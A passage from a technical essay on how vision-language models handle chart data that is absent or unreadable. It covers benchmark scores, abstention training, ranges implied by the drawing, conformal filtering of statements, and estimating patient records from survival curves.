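The paper tests ChartVSR on 1,200 difficult charts that average more than 20 data points each. On the harder part of the set, with a 5% error allowed in each number, ChartVSR scored 49.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.1. With 10% allowed, Gemini led 66.4 to 63.7. When the numbers had to match exactly, both scored almost zero.

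Those near-zero scores are probably not all due to poor perception, since an exact match can require digits finer than the chart's pixels show.

These comparisons also don't show how much the pointing itself contributes. ChartVSR is built on a small open model, but it was trained on about 800,000 newly generated charts that the other models didn't have. A controlled test would compare it with the same model trained on the same charts to give values directly, without pointing.

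Pointing should make a model less likely to invent data points that aren't in the chart, because it would have to point to empty background. This could be extended to require a position in the image for every number in the output. For a boxplot, that rule would allow the median and quartiles but exclude forty raw samples that aren't drawn. It wouldn't catch every hidden value. A model can point to each wedge of a pie chart and still write 20, 30 and 50 as if they were sales figures, when the wedges show only shares of the total. In a 3D scatter plot, every marker has a position in the image, but its depth is still missing.

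### Training a model to say what is missing

Training can also include answers such as "not shown" and "unreadable". The distinction is useful because a user can fix an unreadable label with a sharper scan but has to ask the chart's author for a total the chart doesn't show.

After such training, one of Ahmed and colleagues' models declined up to a quarter of valid questions. The training data also has to pair refusals with the questions the model can't answer, as in the trivia experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues. For charts, the program that draws the image can assign "not shown" reliably because it has a record of what it drew.

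In reinforcement learning, a penalty for wrong totals can make "not shown" the better answer, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The right size for the penalty depends on how likely the model is to guess correctly.

If a correct total earns 1 point and "not shown" earns nothing, a penalty above half a point for a wrong total is enough to discourage guessing when three totals are equally common. But if 80% of the charts in the training set have a total of 100, the penalty must be above 4 points. If all of them do, no penalty will work, because guessing 100 is always right in training.

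The answer key causes this problem and should be based on what the image shows. If a pie chart has no printed total, the only correct answer to a question about the total is then "not shown", whatever the original data were. Adding a copy of the chart with the total printed, as in the paired test suggested earlier, encourages the model to look for the text.

Labels for "unreadable" are harder to produce, since they depend on how badly the image is damaged and how much detail the model can resolve. A developer could blur a chart in small steps and find the point at which different printed digits look the same. Beyond that point, the blurred copy no longer shows which digits were printed. Developers who blur training images to make a model more robust therefore create new undetermined targets if they keep the original answers for copies that no longer show them.

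In chart-to-code generation, the model can still write the program and note in a comment what the chart does not show, for example `shares = [20, 30, 50]  # percentages; total not shown`.

### Ranges that follow from the drawing

An image often limits the range of a hidden value without determining it exactly, and a model can report that range. The histogram described earlier has a bar of height 2 from 0 to 10 and a bar of height 1 from 10 to 20. The lowest possible mean of the data is (0 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 3.3, and the highest is (10 + 10 + 20)/3, or about 13.3. Two datasets that would produce this histogram, [1, 4, 12] and [8, 9, 19], have means of 5.7 and 12, both inside the range.

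If a boxplot of many samples has whiskers at 1 and 5, quartiles at 2 and 4, and a median of 3, about a quarter of the samples lie in each unit of the scale. Their mean must then be between about 2.5 and 3.5. A model that reports this range gives the user useful information without inventing anything.

These ranges follow from how the chart was drawn, so they hold for any dataset that produces it. But if the model misreads the visible values, the range will be wrong too. Widening the range by the likely reading error helps. With an uncertainty of 0.1 in every value, the boxplot range becomes roughly 2.4 to 3.6.

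Sometimes the range is too wide to be useful. The total behind an unlabelled pie chart could be any positive number, so "not shown" is clearer. Captions can similarly use a less specific description, such as "several vehicles", in place of an uncertain count. This removes detail, as it did in the captions adapted with KnowAda.

Ranges are also hard to express in code, because a plotting function needs specific numbers. The program has to use values within the range and state the range in a comment.

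### Filtering statements with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use a set of checked examples to control how often a system makes errors. Developers can apply them to captions or to answers made up of separate statements.

Suppose people have checked a model's statements about 99 charts, and each statement has a confidence score. For each chart, the developer records the highest score of any unsupported statement, or zero if there was none. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers. When the model describes a new chart, the system keeps only the statements that score above the threshold.

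If the new chart comes from the same source as the others, its highest unsupported score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, and in those cases no unsupported statement remains. With *n* checked charts and an acceptable failure rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest number, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

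and the probability that no unsupported statement remains is at least 1 − *α*. The brackets mean rounding up. This works even if the confidence scores are poor.

Poor scores make the filter delete more. If a model gives invented samples the same confidence score as the median, the threshold that removes the samples will also remove the median. The guarantee sets no minimum on how much is left, so a system that deleted every statement would satisfy it.

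The 90% is also an average over all charts. If one chart in twenty is a boxplot, the system could leave invented samples in every boxplot description and still meet its target. Preventing this requires a separate threshold for boxplots, with enough checked boxplots to set it. The guarantee also no longer holds if users' charts come from a different source than the checked ones.

For hidden data, the most important choice is whether checkers compare statements with the original dataset or only with the image. If they use the dataset, they accept correct guesses. Suppose 95% of the pie charts have a total of 100 and the model always states that total. The filter could keep the statement and meet its 90% target, although none of the images shows the total. If the checkers use only the image, they mark the total as unsupported every time.

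The same caution applies to a conformal range, which is designed to contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. If a collection of pie charts has totals of 10, 100 and 1,000 equally often, such a range would have to run from 10 to 1,000. It would reflect the totals in the collection, whereas the range of 3.3 to 13.3 above follows from the histogram itself.

Filtering suits captions better than programs, because you can delete a sentence about the total and still have a readable caption, but a plotting script won't run without its list of values.

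### Estimating patient data from survival curves

People sometimes have good reason to estimate hidden data from a chart. Medical trials often publish a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the estimated share of patients still alive over time. Researchers who want to combine several trials need to know how long each patient was followed and whether the patient died, but journals rarely print those records.

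The curve drops whenever patients die. Let *S*ⱼ be its height after the *j*th drop, *n*ⱼ the number of patients still under observation just before it, and *d*ⱼ the number who die. The curve follows the rule

*S*ⱼ = *S*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ)

so that *d*ⱼ = *n*ⱼ × (1 − *S*ⱼ/*S*ⱼ₋₁). The drop gives the share of patients who died but not the number. One death among 10 patients and 100 deaths among 1,000 both take the curve from 1.0 to 0.9, much as different totals give the same pie chart.

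Many journals print the number of patients at risk beneath the curve at regular intervals, which supplies the scale. The figure usually doesn't show when patients left the study for reasons other than death, which statisticians call censoring. Guyot and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data*, assume that these patients leave at a steady rate between one printed number and the next. They guess how many left, calculate the deaths from the drops in the curve, and adjust the guess until the result matches the next printed number.

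Suppose a trial starts with 100 patients, the curve drops to 0.90 at month 3, and 80 patients are at risk at month 6. If 10 patients leave at a steady rate over the six months, 5 have left by month 3 and 95 remain. The drop implies 9.5 deaths, which rounds to 10. Another 5 patients leave by month 6, so 95 − 10 − 5 = 80 remain, which matches the printed number.

Other histories also fit the curve. If everyone who left did so before month 3, then 11 patients left and 9 of the remaining 89 died. The curve would drop to 0.899, which looks the same in print. The assumption therefore changes the number of deaths by one here, and a researcher can report that. Some curves mark each departure with a small tick, which shows the times and makes the assumption unnecessary.

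When Guyot and colleagues checked their method against published results, it reproduced survival percentages and median survival times well. Its hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups, were reasonably accurate only if the publication gave the numbers at risk or the total number of deaths. Otherwise, the method had to rely on an assumption in place of the missing information.

The reconstructed records can help estimate average survival across several trials. They cannot show whether older patients did worse, because they contain no ages and no single record describes a real patient. A label kept with the data file should identify the records as estimates from a published curve, and specify the figure and the assumption about censoring.

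If a vision-language model reads the curve, its errors also affect the estimate. Reading a drop to 0.88 instead of 0.90 would raise the estimated deaths from 9.5 to 11.4. Redrawing the curve from the estimated records and comparing it with the original would catch such an error, but it couldn't show whether patients left the study early or late.

A boxplot of forty measurements shows much less about the data. It usually omits the sample count, and it doesn't show how the values are spread within each quarter. Someone could still generate samples by assuming a normal distribution, but most of the information in them would come from that assumption.

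The table compares the methods by what they change and which of the two problems they address.

| Method | What it changes | Absent information | Perception limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the redrawn chart | Reward | No: alternatives score equally, but the model still invents values | Yes, if the comparison is fine enough |
| Marking positions first | Output form and check | Only for points that aren't in the chart | Yes |
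| Abstention training | Target or reward | Yes, if the answer key comes from the image | Yes, if the training data include unreadable cases |
| Ranges from the drawing rule | Output form | Yes, where the image sets useful limits | Only if the range allows for reading errors |
| Conformal filtering | Check | Yes, on average, if people check against the image | Yes, on average |
| Reconstruction under stated assumptions | Output form | Yes, as labelled estimates | No |
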